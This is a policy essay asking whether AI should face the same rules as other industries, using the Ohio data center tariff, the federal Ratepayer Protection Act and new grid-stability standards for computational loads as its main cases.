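# Should AI Face the Same Rules as Other Industries?

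## The claim that AI should get the same rules as everyone else

Governments regulate the data centers that run artificial intelligence, the products that companies build with it, and the underlying models. In all three areas, people who otherwise disagree argue that AI should face the same rules as any other industry. The Data Center Coalition, the trade association for American data center operators, urged Pennsylvania's utility regulator to set electricity terms by a customer's size to avoid "singling out specific sectors in a way that could be perceived as discriminatory." Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, complained in a July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, that a New York health inspector can shut a sandwich shop over rats in the kitchen but cannot stop its owner from releasing an AI system that nobody knows how to control.

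The Coalition and Tegmark both make the parity argument, that AI should face the same rules as other industries. The Coalition uses it to oppose a special burden on AI, and Tegmark to oppose a special exemption. Both accept some rules. The Coalition told the Pennsylvania regulator that multi-year contracts and minimum monthly bills are reasonable for customers whose demand forces a utility to build, provided the terms depend on a customer's size and effect on the grid. Tegmark wants companies to show that a system is safe before they release it, as drug makers must.

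Both arguments assume that the law should treat like cases alike, but that principle settles nothing until someone explains how the cases are alike. So a person can accept one argument and reject the other. An executive might object when a legislature sets different electricity rules for data centers and steel mills, and also object when it proposes testing AI models the way it tests medicines. These objections are consistent if data centers resemble steel mills in the ways that matter to the electricity rule, and AI models don't resemble medicines in the ways that matter to the drug rule. Both are factual claims, and the executive has to defend each separately.

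### Sandwiches, milk, washing machines and tigers

Much of a parity argument therefore depends on the comparator, the industry or product to which the speaker likens AI. Critics of AI's present treatment have chosen very different ones. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) credits the sandwich-shop line to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and notes that California's 2025 law on the most capable models has made it less true, though it still holds at the federal level. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC that a washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI, according to *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026). *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) reports that he made the same point about milk while calling for incident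 reports and an emergency brake for developers. The law professor Daniel Solove uses tigers as his comparator in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* (Solove, 2026), where he writes that AI "evades rules that apply to nearly everything else."

The things AI is compared to face very different rules. A sandwich shop needs a permit and gets inspected, but nobody approves each new sandwich. Washing machines go on sale in the United States without government safety approval, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission acts afterwards, through recalls. A drug maker needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug. Private citizens mostly cannot get a pet tiger, because Congress closed off new private ownership in 2022. "Regulate AI like everything else" could mean recalls, inspections, approvals or something close to a ban.

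Tegmark's sketch also exaggerates the gap between AI and other industries. His inspector concedes that it would be legal to release an AI that makes bioweapons for terrorists, but federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly help an organization make a biological weapon. Tegmark counts the rules specific to a trade and leaves out the general laws that apply to everyone. He is right that the timing differs, since inspectors check a kitchen before a customer falls ill.

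People often argue past each other because they compare AI to different industries. David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI czar, objected that a dedicated agency, a "DMV for AI," would leave models waiting in long queues for testing and approval. Kahn answers that San Francisco has food-safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks regulation itself kills competition, but it doesn't address the worry about queues, because restaurants don't wait for approval of their menus. The drug industry, one of Tegmark's comparisons, would be a better test of Sacks's claim.

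Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, criticizes a dedicated agency for the opposite reason. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she writes that AI companies have sought their own regulator, immunity from the laws against collusion, and federal preemption, which would displace state laws. In her view, these requests all aim to detach AI from ordinary law. Sacks sees a dedicated agency as a special burden on AI, while Teachout sees it as a special exemption, so both can argue that AI should get the same rules as everyone else.

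Which industries AI is compared with matters just as much to those industries. In 2026, Congress took up a bill to make very large electricity customers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Manufacturing groups asked Congress to narrow the bill to spare their own energy-intensive plants, Argus Media reports. The House committee limited the bill to data centers, a change that Davidson (2026), in *House committee narrows data center energy bill*, thought might end up in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026), the Coalition protested that households would remain exposed to the costs of growth in other industries.

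### Neutral rules and specific rules

The Coalition's version of the argument fits the legal doctrine of technology neutrality. A technology-neutral rule applies because of an effect, a function or a size, whatever technology produces it, while a technology-specific rule applies because someone uses a named technology or method. Emissions trading is neutral because a power company must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits but may cut its emissions however it likes. Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 was specific because it gave legal force to electronic signatures made with one technique, public-key cryptography, in which a signer uses a secret key and anyone can check the result with a matching public one. In 2000 Congress chose a neutral rule that recognized electronic signatures generally, and Utah repealed its act a few years later.

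The principle of technology neutrality spread in the late 1990s, when governments were writing their first rules for electronic commerce and opening telephone monopolies to competition. The Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce called for rules that neither require nor assume a particular technology. The European Union put neutrality into its 2002 telecommunications framework directive, expecting that competition between networks would let it withdraw many of its rules over time.

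Defenders of neutral rules usually give three justifications, and the Data Center Coalition used all three in one sentence of its Pennsylvania comments. The first is that neutral rules are fair between competitors, since a burden on one technology sends business to its rivals. The Coalition made this point by objecting to rules that single out sectors. The second is that neutral rules last, because legislators cannot foresee what people will be using in ten years. The Coalition said a size-based definition is less likely to go out of date. The third is that neutral rules target harms and leave the choice of tools alone. The harm in the Coalition's case is a cost, and it invoked cost causation, the utility-law principle that the customer who causes a cost pays it.

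The last of these matters most because the others depend on it. Treating competitors equally is fair only if they do comparable harm, and a durable rule is useful only if it continues to cover the harm it was meant to address.

Technology neutrality has long had critics. In a 2006 essay, the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops asked whether regulation of information technology should be technology-neutral, and found that people used the slogan for several separate aims. His main worry was legal certainty. The more abstract a rule's wording, the harder it is for a firm to tell whether the rule covers it, and the more decisions are left to the courts, agencies and standards bodies that fill in the details. He suggested ways to ease the trade-off between general wording and certainty, including a general statute with more specific rules beneath it, and sunset clauses, which make a rule expire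 unless lawmakers renew it.

Neutral wording can also favor technologies that are already cheap. A carbon price encourages the least expensive cut in emissions available today, which usually comes from a mature technology. Solar panels became cheap partly because Germany and other countries paid specifically for solar power when it was still expensive. Opponents of technology-specific law argue that special rules protect incumbents. Both arguments can be right, because special rules tend to protect established firms that can afford lawyers and lobbyists, while neutral rules tend to favor older technologies, which have had longer to get cheap.

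Brad Greenberg's 2016 article *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* disputes the claim that technology-neutral rules last, using copyright law as its main case. Someone who drafts a rule for every future technology still has the present ones in mind. In the Copyright Act of 1976, Congress covered transmissions by any device or process, including those not yet invented, but it was thinking largely of cable television. In 2014 the Supreme Court applied those words to Aereo, a company that assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna and streamed them a private copy of a broadcast over the internet. Although the text was neutral, the majority ruled against Aereo largely because it looked so much like a cable company of the 1970s.

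The European Union ran into the same difficulty before its AI Act passed. The European Commission presented its 2021 proposal as technology-neutral and future-proof, and sorted AI systems by their intended use. Then general-purpose chatbots spread in late 2022. They have no single intended use, so legislators had to add separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones above a threshold measured in training computation. Without this technology-specific addition, the law would have been out of date from the start.

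The drafting of the same Act also showed that "neutral" is ambiguous unless people specify what a law is neutral between. The Act's definition of AI covers both machine learning and older logic-based methods, so the Act is neutral among AI techniques but not between AI and other software. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that this broad definition violated neutrality because only opaque machine-learning systems raise new concerns. But a law confined to machine learning would have been more technology-specific.

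### The law of the horse

The best-known version of this dispute began in 1996, when Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace that it was not a distinct subject. He compared it to the law of the horse, a course that a former dean of the law school had been proud not to offer. Easterbrook argued that reading every case about horse sales, races, kicks and veterinary care would leave a student with a poor grasp of contracts and torts (the law of civil wrongs), while learning those general subjects would make the horse cases easy to handle. He wanted lawyers to treat computer networks the same way, by getting the general law of property right and then applying it. He doubted that judges and legislators understood the new technology well enough to tailor rules to it, and he thought they should settle for clear rules, property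 rights where none existed, and institutions that help people bargain.

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, answered in 1999 with *The Law of the Horse*. He accepted the point about horses but argued that cyberspace, unlike horses, teaches something general about regulation. Law, social norms, prices, and what he called architecture, the way a place is physically or technically built, all constrain what people do. Legal rules depend on architecture without mentioning it. In Lessig's example, a state can forbid shops to sell pornography to children, and the rule works because a clerk can see that a customer is ten years old. An online seller in 1999 could not see the customer, so the same rule applied word for word to the internet would have protected children much less. To restore that protection, a legislature would have had to change the architecture, for instance by requiring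 some kind of age credential in the software.

So Lessig had found that Easterbrook's advice to apply old general rules to new areas depends on whether the background facts those rules rely on hold there too. They held for Easterbrook's horses, since a horse that kicks someone is in plain view and has an owner.

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* makes a fuller version of the case Easterbrook made thirty years earlier. Dickinson argues that technologies from the printing press to generative AI have set off the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation, and that the general law of torts, contract, property and crime was usually adequate. He gives two reasons for caution about new laws. The first is that legislators must guess where a technology is going and write that guess into law. The second is that organized companies shape the rules meant for them, and agencies find their own rules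 so hard to amend that the rules become outdated. Dickinson concludes that legal change in response to technology should be rare, modest and general.

One of Dickinson's examples is a Mississippi statute that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small platform, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, also small, said it lacked the means to comply. Much as in Lessig's example, a shop clerk can check age at a glance, but an online platform needs an identity system, which large platforms can afford. Dickinson is right that the cost falls hardest on small platforms. But the case does not show that general law would have protected the children, and Dickinson's preferred tools also have limits. A tort suit comes after the injury, and it requires a victim who knows who caused it and a defendant who can pay.

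### Four questions to put to a parity argument

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell explained when lawsuits control a risk well and when regulation does better. He considered who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. These considerations and Lessig's suggest four questions for anyone who says that two industries deserve the same rules.

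Any two things differ in endless ways, and a difference is relevant to a rule only if it bears on the rule's purpose. If a park bans bicycles from a footpath to protect walkers from collisions, the ban should also cover electric scooters, because they can hit walkers too, even though they have no pedals.

The next question is whether AI produces that harm or cost in the same way, and on the same scale, as the industry it is being compared with. If the scales differ, identical rules can have very unequal effects. Engineers have long used a rule of thumb that road wear rises with the fourth power of the weight on an axle. By that rule, a truck axle with ten times the load of a car axle does about ten thousand times the damage, so a flat charge per mile leaves car drivers paying for damage done by trucks. Such a difference calls for a different charge or a higher standard, but it may not call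 for a rule specific to trucks, since a charge based on axle weight would cover them anyway.

Two industries can be alike in other respects and still need different treatment if the existing regulator can detect violations and enforce the rules in only one of them. Lessig's example is a shop clerk, who can usually see that a customer is a child, while a website often cannot. For years Volkswagen's diesel cars were subject to the same American emissions limits as other cars and passed because their software recognized the laboratory test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road they emitted many times the limit. A regulator that cannot detect violations unintentionally exempts the industry from the rule. The remedy may be better tests, more staff or a right of access, with no change to the limit.

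Finally, if a rule acts only after harm, it matters whether the harm can be undone or paid for. When money can roughly compensate the victim and the injurer can pay, liability is often enough, and it avoids the delay of advance approval. Thalidomide, the drug Tegmark cited, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it, and damages could not reverse them. The United States had only a handful of cases because a 1938 law already required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and Frances Kelsey, the Food and Drug Administration reviewer who handled the application, repeatedly refused to accept the evidence submitted.

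## Data centers and the cost of the grid

Electricity pricing is a good first test of the parity argument because utility regulators have had to decide for more than a century which customers are alike. In most of the United States, a single company owns the wires in each area, and a state commission decides what it may charge. The commission works out how much the company needs to collect in a year, including a return for its investors, and divides that sum among groups of customers called rate classes, such as households, small businesses and heavy industry.

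Utility commissions try to charge each class of customers for the costs it causes, a principle called cost causation. Fuel costs rise with energy use, so each class pays for fuel roughly in proportion to its consumption. Wires and power plants have to be big enough for the busiest hours of the year, so commissions mostly split their cost by how much power each class draws in those hours. A factory that takes steady power at high voltage therefore pays less per unit than a household, which uses the most power on hot evenings and needs miles of local wiring to reach it.

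Utilities normally charge different customers different prices, but the law forbids undue discrimination, which means treating similarly placed customers differently without a reason the law accepts. Ohio's statute bars a utility from charging one customer more than another for the same service "under substantially the same circumstances and conditions," and the state's commission decides when circumstances differ. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, has separate terms for schools, churches, fairs and automakers, according to Evans (2025), in *Ohio regulators turn down appeal, OK utility's data center billing plan*. A rate class can therefore be based on the type of customer, as long as there is a real difference in what that type costs to serve. The dispute over data centers is about whether serving them costs a different amount than serving other customers of the same size.

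### How the neighbors end up paying

Suppose a customer asks for 200 megawatts (MW), about what 150,000 American homes use on average. The utility upgrades a line to carry it, at a cost of $10 million a year, or $50,000 per MW, but the customer uses only 80 MW. If the utility bills by use, the customer pays $4 million and other customers pay the remaining $6 million, because a utility commission normally lets a utility recover its reasonable costs.

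The usual remedy is a minimum bill, which makes a customer pay for a fixed share of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. With an 85% minimum, Ohio's figure for a data center of this size, the customer pays for 170 MW, or $8.5 million, and other customers pay $1.5 million. The calculation is the same for any type of business, so a steel mill that reserved 200 MW and used 80 would leave other customers with the same bill.

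### The Ratepayer Protection Act

As introduced in 2026, the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) covered any project with a peak demand of 100 MW or more. Manufacturing groups asked Congress to narrow it. House leaders did so shortly before the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 52 to 0 on July 21, according to Davidson (2026), in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*. The new definition covers facilities that need power primarily "to operate information technology infrastructure and related systems," as quoted in Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The House passed the bill 417 to 3 on September 16.

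Despite that support, the bill would only require states to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the power plants and transmission lines that utilities build to serve them. It amends the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, a 1978 law under which Congress sends standards to state commissions, which must hold a proceeding on each standard but may reject it. States would have a year to start and two years to finish. Congress has a constitutional reason for leaving the decision to states. The Supreme Court upheld the 1978 law's approach by a single vote in 1982 and has since held that Congress cannot order states to regulate as it directs. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm cited in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026), expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making.

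Senate Democrats thought the voluntary House bill too weak. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico blocked its quick passage on September 17 and offered a mandatory bill instead, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). His bill was stricter and also more neutral between industries, because it would make both "hyperscalers," the companies that run the largest data centers, and other large-load customers finance the grid infrastructure they need. On September 30, a motion to take up the House bill won 57 of the 60 votes it needed, with four Democrats in favor, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). The Senate had not returned to the bill by early December, and it will die if this Congress ends in January without a vote.

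The Data Center Coalition, Microsoft and Google had backed the 100 MW version, and the coalition protested against the narrowing in July. The American Iron and Steel Institute and the Industrial Energy Consumers of America endorsed the change, and the steel institute's president said it would let the industry keep investing in American manufacturing. Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* called for one standard and a separate rate class for every customer of 100 MW or more, on the grounds that a steel mill, chip factory or refinery of that size puts the same demand on the grid. The arithmetic above supports this for the cost of a line.

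*Data Center Industry Pushes Back on Being Singled Out for Power Costs* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Josh Levi, the Coalition's president, argued at a Washington conference on December 1 that comparable factories should face the same duty to pay for what utilities build for them. Tashia Roberson-Wing, an aide to Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio, answered that people know too little about big AI sites to "lump everything together." That is a reasonable concern for a town deciding whether to accept a data center, since residents may not know how it will affect their water or land. It is a weaker reason for a special cost rule, because a utility can set a minimum bill without understanding the customer's business. The utility needs to know how likely the customer is to use the power it asked for, and there is some evidence on that from Ohio.

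### Ohio writes a tariff for data centers

The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new agreements with data centers in central Ohio in March 2023, and in May 2024 it applied for a special tariff, a published set of terms for serving a class of customers. By then more than 50 customers were asking for over 30,000 MW at about 90 sites. Peak demand in the area was about 4,000 MW in 2023, and the company had already signed agreements that would add another 4,000 MW by 2030.

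The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved a version of the tariff on July 9, 2025. Its order, which Walmart (2025) attached to a filing in a Florida rate case, applies to new data centers above 25 MW, including cryptocurrency mines, and to existing ones that grow by more than that. The minimum bill starts at 60% of reserved capacity for the smallest customers covered and reaches its ceiling of 85% at around 117 MW. Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, a law firm's summary, gives the previous minimum as 65%. At that rate the customer in the example would have paid $6.5 million, so the new tariff takes another $2 million a year off its neighbors' bills, which is a real protection but much smaller than a comparison with no minimum would suggest.

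The contract runs for a build-up period of up to four years and then for eight more. A customer can leave after the fifth of those eight years by paying an exit fee of three years' minimum charges, or $25.5 million for the customer in the example. Only three years remain at that point, so the customer is paying the rest of its minimum charges at once. Developers with weaker credit must also provide a parent company's guarantee, or collateral worth half of their minimum charges. Utilities usually pay off transmission lines over several decades, so other customers still carry some risk after the contract ends.

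PUCO could instead have adopted a rival settlement that covered any new customer above 50 MW, whatever its industry. Its signers included Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center arm, the Data Center Coalition and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's energy group (PUCO, 2025). For a 200 MW customer, the rival minimum bill was between 75% and 85%, depending on the length of the contract. The two plans were therefore close on the term that matters most at a big site, and differed more in which customers they covered. The rival plan would have required AEP Ohio to prove first that the local transmission system was short of capacity.

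PUCO's staff objected that data centers under 50 MW could still reserve far more capacity than they needed without a long commitment. The staff also objected that the plan kept large customers in a program that bases transmission charges on their use in one or a few peak hours. A data center that ran its own generators in those hours might pay little or nothing for transmission. Both objections are good, but neither requires a tariff that names data centers. PUCO could have kept the neutral definition, lowered the threshold to 25 MW and closed the loophole for everyone.

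### Was it undue discrimination?

The Coalition argued that the tariff unlawfully discriminates against data centers because of their line of business. It also said that AEP Ohio had never produced a study tying the charges to costs, and that the only quantitative analysis in the case, by an expert the Coalition relied on, put the minimum charges far above what the new transmission required. Others pointed out that the tariff also applies to parts of Ohio outside the Columbus area that have spare transmission capacity. An industrial customers' group replied that the grid is interconnected, so use in one place affects the rest. In September 2025, PUCO denied the Coalition's request for a rehearing. Evans reports that PUCO relied on "actual, material differences" in the service that data centers need, and said that the reliability problem in central Ohio was "specifically driven by data centers."

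Some of the differences AEP Ohio described in its application have little to do with the rule. The company said that data centers often draw more than 95% of their maximum power around the clock, but steady use normally makes a customer cheaper to serve. It also said that data centers tend to do less for the local economy than other industries, which may well be true but has no bearing on who caused a power line to be built. Its claim that some data centers lack fixed structures and could easily move is relevant, since a customer that leaves strands the investment. But that claim fits a shipping container full of cryptocurrency miners much better than a campus that cost several billion dollars. The Arkansas and Wyoming decisions that PUCO cited in support both concerned cryptocurrency.

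The most convincing difference between data centers and other industries was the queue of requests for power. Developers had requested more than seven times the region's peak demand, and AEP Ohio could not tell which of them were serious. Building enough grid capacity for all of them would have been absurd, and building it for the wrong ones would have left other customers paying for it.

WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* reports that AEP Ohio's projection of new data center demand fell from 30,000 MW to about 5,700 MW once a tariff required developers to commit money. Signed agreements covered 5,642 MW of the remaining demand. The company took the drop as proof that the tariff works, while the manufacturers took it as proof that the 30,000 MW figure had been speculative. I think both can be right, because AEP Ohio justified the tariff with an inflated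 figure and the tariff then brought it down.

The fall alone does not show which term caused it. Applicants also had to pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for a study, show that they controlled a specific site, and sign within 60 days, and some may have gone elsewhere. Even so, AEP Ohio expects about 18,000 MW of projects by 2035, counting contracts it signed earlier. That is roughly twice the recent peak demand of all its Ohio customers.

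The manufacturers appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025). The state's consumers' counsel, who represents households, filed a brief defending the tariff on March 24, 2026. Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026), which reports the brief, also names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as appellants, though the manufacturers' announcement mentions only their own association. No ruling had appeared by early December. The court usually defers to PUCO on questions of fact, so the outcome may depend largely on how much evidence the justices see for those "material differences."

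### Why manufacturers took opposite sides

Ohio's manufacturers went to court against a rule that does not apply to them, while national steel producers welcomed a very similar federal bill, mostly because the two groups had faced different alternatives. The first draft of the federal bill covered new steel mills of 100 MW or more, and an amendment exempted them. AEP Ohio had never proposed to cover factories in its data center tariff, so Ohio's manufacturers gained no exemption. They saw the tariff mainly as a precedent, since a commission that can set separate rules for one kind of heavy user can later do the same to another. Their president, Ryan Augsburger, said it "could be used to hammer manufacturers."

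Ohio industry was also divided. The Ohio Energy Group, which represents large industrial customers, signed the settlement that PUCO approved. Its members had good reason to, since factories also pay when another customer uses less power than expected.

Other customers also pay when data centers push up the price of power, and a minimum bill does little to prevent this. When demand outruns supply in a regional market, the price rises for every buyer, whoever paid for the wires. Electricity costs at the Belden Brick Company in Sugarcreek, Ohio, rose by 90% in 2025, largely because of demand from data centers in the region, according to Reuters' *Big Tech data centers are driving up power bills* (2026). In August 2026, PUCO addressed part of the problem by requiring data centers to give 180 days' notice before returning to AEP Ohio's default supply. The utility then buys their power separately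 and charges them the whole cost (PUCO, 2026).

### What other states chose

States that wrote rules for very large customers in 2025 split over whether to name the industry.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (AEP Ohio) | Data centers above 25 MW | Minimum bill of up to 85%, for eight years after the build-up |
| Oregon (statute) | Data centers and cryptocurrency mines above 20 MW | Separate rate class, contracts of at least ten years |
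| Indiana (Indiana Michigan Power) | Any new customer of 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW in total | Minimum bill of 80%, for twelve years after the build-up |
| Georgia (Georgia Power) | Any new customer above 100 MW | Minimum bills and longer contracts, which the commission's staff can inspect |
| Texas (statute) | Any new customer of 75 MW or more | Study fee of at least $100,000, disclosure of duplicate requests |

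Oregon's definition leaves out the state's chip factories, which are among its largest electricity users. Indiana's neutral rule has terms about as strict as Ohio's. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition signed the settlement behind it, along with consumer advocates. That is only one case, but it suggests that the companies' complaint in Ohio was not just a pretext for avoiding a minimum bill. The Georgia rule, included in Walmart's filing, requires the utility to use its discretion so that existing customers pay none of the cost of adding new ones.

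The Texas law is the most interesting of these for the parity argument because it directly targets speculative requests. A customer must disclose any request for similar service elsewhere in the state whose approval would lead it to change or drop the first. The rule would apply equally to any data center developer or steelmaker that shops one project around five utilities.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, also took an industry-neutral approach. In June 2026 it ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to propose changes to how they connect large loads, and it set the threshold at 50 MW for customers in any industry. In July the commission separately took up the question of whether data centers endanger the grid's stability.

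### Whether to name the industry

Defenders of a data center rule can accept the steel mill example and still reply that data centers and steel mills rarely behave alike as customers. Data center developers often ask several utilities for the same power but build in only one place. They can put up a building in about two years, while a major transmission line may take a decade, so the utility has to commit before it knows much about them. They also cluster near fiber lines and other data centers. Steel companies seldom do any of this, and the collapse of the Ohio queue is decent evidence of the difference.

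Data centers differ from other industries in how often they make speculative requests for power, but a utility can check for speculation directly. Deposits, proof of a site and disclosure of duplicate requests discourage it in any industry. Collateral rules already distinguish a company with a top credit rating from a developer with no assets, which the label "data center" does not. The label also excludes risky customers in other industries. If a start-up battery maker reserved 200 MW and went bankrupt, it would fall outside Ohio's data center tariff, and the company's neighbors would pay for the line.

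A size test works worst when projects cluster in one area. Twenty data centers of 40 MW each would add 800 MW to one county, yet all of them would fall under a 50 MW threshold. A commission could lower the threshold for everyone, or count all the new demand that arrives in one part of the grid within a few years. Either approach would push some medium-sized factories into long contracts they probably don't need, which a rule that names data centers would avoid. That advantage might justify a lower threshold for data centers in a place like central Ohio while the queue there consists almost entirely of data centers, but it doesn't justify exempting a 200 MW factory from the rule that applies to a 200 MW data center.

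Steelmakers have one argument that the cost figures leave out. A data center that runs at 95% of its capacity is unaffected by an 85% minimum bill, while a mill that shuts down a furnace in a recession would pay for power it cannot use. But the line still costs $10 million a year, and households pay whatever the mill does not. A state that wants to protect mill jobs can give mills a discount, as many states already do for favored employers, and show other customers what it costs.

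## Data centers and the stability of the grid

A 200 MW data center and a 200 MW steel mill need similar power lines, but they can behave very differently when another line fails. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Over the next minute and a half, demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 MW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards, investigated and reported in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that all of the lost demand came from data centers. Their own equipment had switched them to backup power, and the utility had not disconnected any of them.

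### How a data center drops off the grid

A power grid stores very little energy, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use at each moment. When demand suddenly falls, the generators have less to push against and spin faster, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 cycles a second. Voltage also rises, because less power flows through the lines. Protective equipment shuts power plants down if frequency or voltage strays too far, so a large enough drop in demand could shut down some plants, then others, and end in a blackout.

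The disturbance can begin with an ordinary short circuit, which engineers call a fault. Current surges into the fault, and voltage drops for miles around until circuit breakers disconnect the damaged line. In Virginia, the breakers did this within 66 thousandths of a second each time, but the voltage nearby still fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Servers don't tolerate voltage dips well, so data centers put an uninterruptible power supply between them and the grid. When it detects a dip, it instantly switches the servers to batteries. This keeps the servers running, but the grid loses as much demand as a small town uses. Most battery systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Some data centers use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and their staff usually have to switch back to the grid by hand.

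Many of the Virginia data centers also had controls that count voltage dips and typically switch the whole site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it. Utilities program breakers to reconnect a line automatically after a fault, since lightning faults often clear on their own. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip, six in all. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip, sixteen seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. Both sets of equipment worked as designed, but nobody had checked how the two would interact.

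Frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles a second and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that boosts it. NERC considered neither figure dangerous. It was concerned because operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not for the sudden loss of that much demand.

The remedy is to require ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief disturbance and returning promptly to normal afterwards. A ride-through rule specifies how deep a voltage dip the equipment must withstand, and for how long. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has simulated different cut-off points. *Status Update* (Kang, 2026) reports that frequency was more stable when customers' equipment kept drawing current during deeper dips.

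### From 1,500 MW to almost 3,900

Texas had a similar problem with cryptocurrency mines, warehouses of computers that earn digital currency by doing calculations. Most have no backup power because they lose little when a calculation is interrupted, so their machines stop when power is disturbed. In December 2023, a fault in West Texas took two mines from about 73 MW each to zero, according to ERCOT (2024). Elsewhere in the state, mines cut their use by 17% to 66%. NERC reviewed these incidents in January 2026, and Texas RE's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions* notes that grid operators had expected the mines to stay fully connected.

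Virginia had a much larger event on July 22, 2026, when a line developed a fault in Ashburn, in the densest cluster of data centers in the country. The protection system cleared the fault normally, but data centers across the region switched to their own generators. Early reports put the loss of demand at around 3,000 MW. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) gives 3,800 MW, and PJM (2026), which operates the regional grid, later said nearly 3,900 MW. That is roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors and more than two and a half times the 2024 loss.

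PJM first reported no effect on the reliability of the wider system. In November it said control room staff had managed the event safely, but that load transfers of this size and speed "posed serious threats" to the grid. By then PJM was asking federal regulators for new powers, so it had a reason to stress the danger. The two statements are still compatible, because an event can threaten the grid without damaging it. Henry (2026) reports in *Large Load Risk* that grid frequency spiked across the eastern half of the continent and took longer than usual to recover.

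### What FERC ordered

Six days before the Ashburn event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write binding standards. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until December 31, 2026 to file the first of them. FERC expected changes to NERC's registration rules, which determine who has to obey the standards, by the same date. NERC must also file a work plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

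NERC had already promised to file by the end of 2026, so the order mainly made NERC's own schedule mandatory. FERC said it acted because computational loads had caused or contributed to several disturbances, and because data centers were adding demand too fast for it to rely on voluntary deadlines.

FERC's order for new reliability standards cites NERC's proposed definition of computational load, "power demand from information technology equipment, such as servers, storage, and networking hardware." The order covers only computing, whereas FERC's June order on connecting large loads applies to every industry. According to Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026), in *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*, FERC left the size threshold to NERC, and owners who have to register could face penalties of up to about $1.58 million per violation per day.

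### What the first standards require

NERC's first three standards mostly concern information. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes the August draft, which would require owners to tell grid planners how their sites respond to disturbances, including the settings that make them disconnect, and to update that information at least every 13 months. Owners would also have to follow grid operators' instructions, keep a working line of communication with the operators and record what happens during faults. Much of this copies duties that power companies already have.

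The draft does not require data centers to ride through grid disturbances, a requirement NERC left for a later standard. These rules alone would not have kept the Ashburn data centers connected in July, although planners would have known much more about what to expect.

The standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They cover computational loads of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or higher (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The proposal becomes binding only if FERC approves it.

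NERC's spring draft of the registration criteria started at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts, and the higher threshold may exempt some of the sites that matter. Wilson and colleagues write that the 1,500 MW lost in 2024 came from 60 connection points, an average of about 25 MW each. The August draft adds up all the connection points of a single site, which helps with large campuses. But a standalone 30 MW data center would be exempt, and a cluster of fifty would amount to 1,500 MW.

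PJM's proposal, filed with FERC on November 16, includes a ride-through requirement. It would apply to computational loads of 50 MW or more from January 16, 2027, and give existing sites a year to comply. PJM says the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had been following it. Texas approved its own ride-through rule on July 9, 2026, and it took effect on August 1.

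### The better comparison is a power plant

Grid frequency falls when a large power plant suddenly disconnects, because supply drops, and rises when a large data center disconnects, because demand drops. Either way, one owner's protective settings can disturb everyone else on the network. Since 2016, a NERC standard has restricted the voltage and frequency settings at which generators may disconnect.

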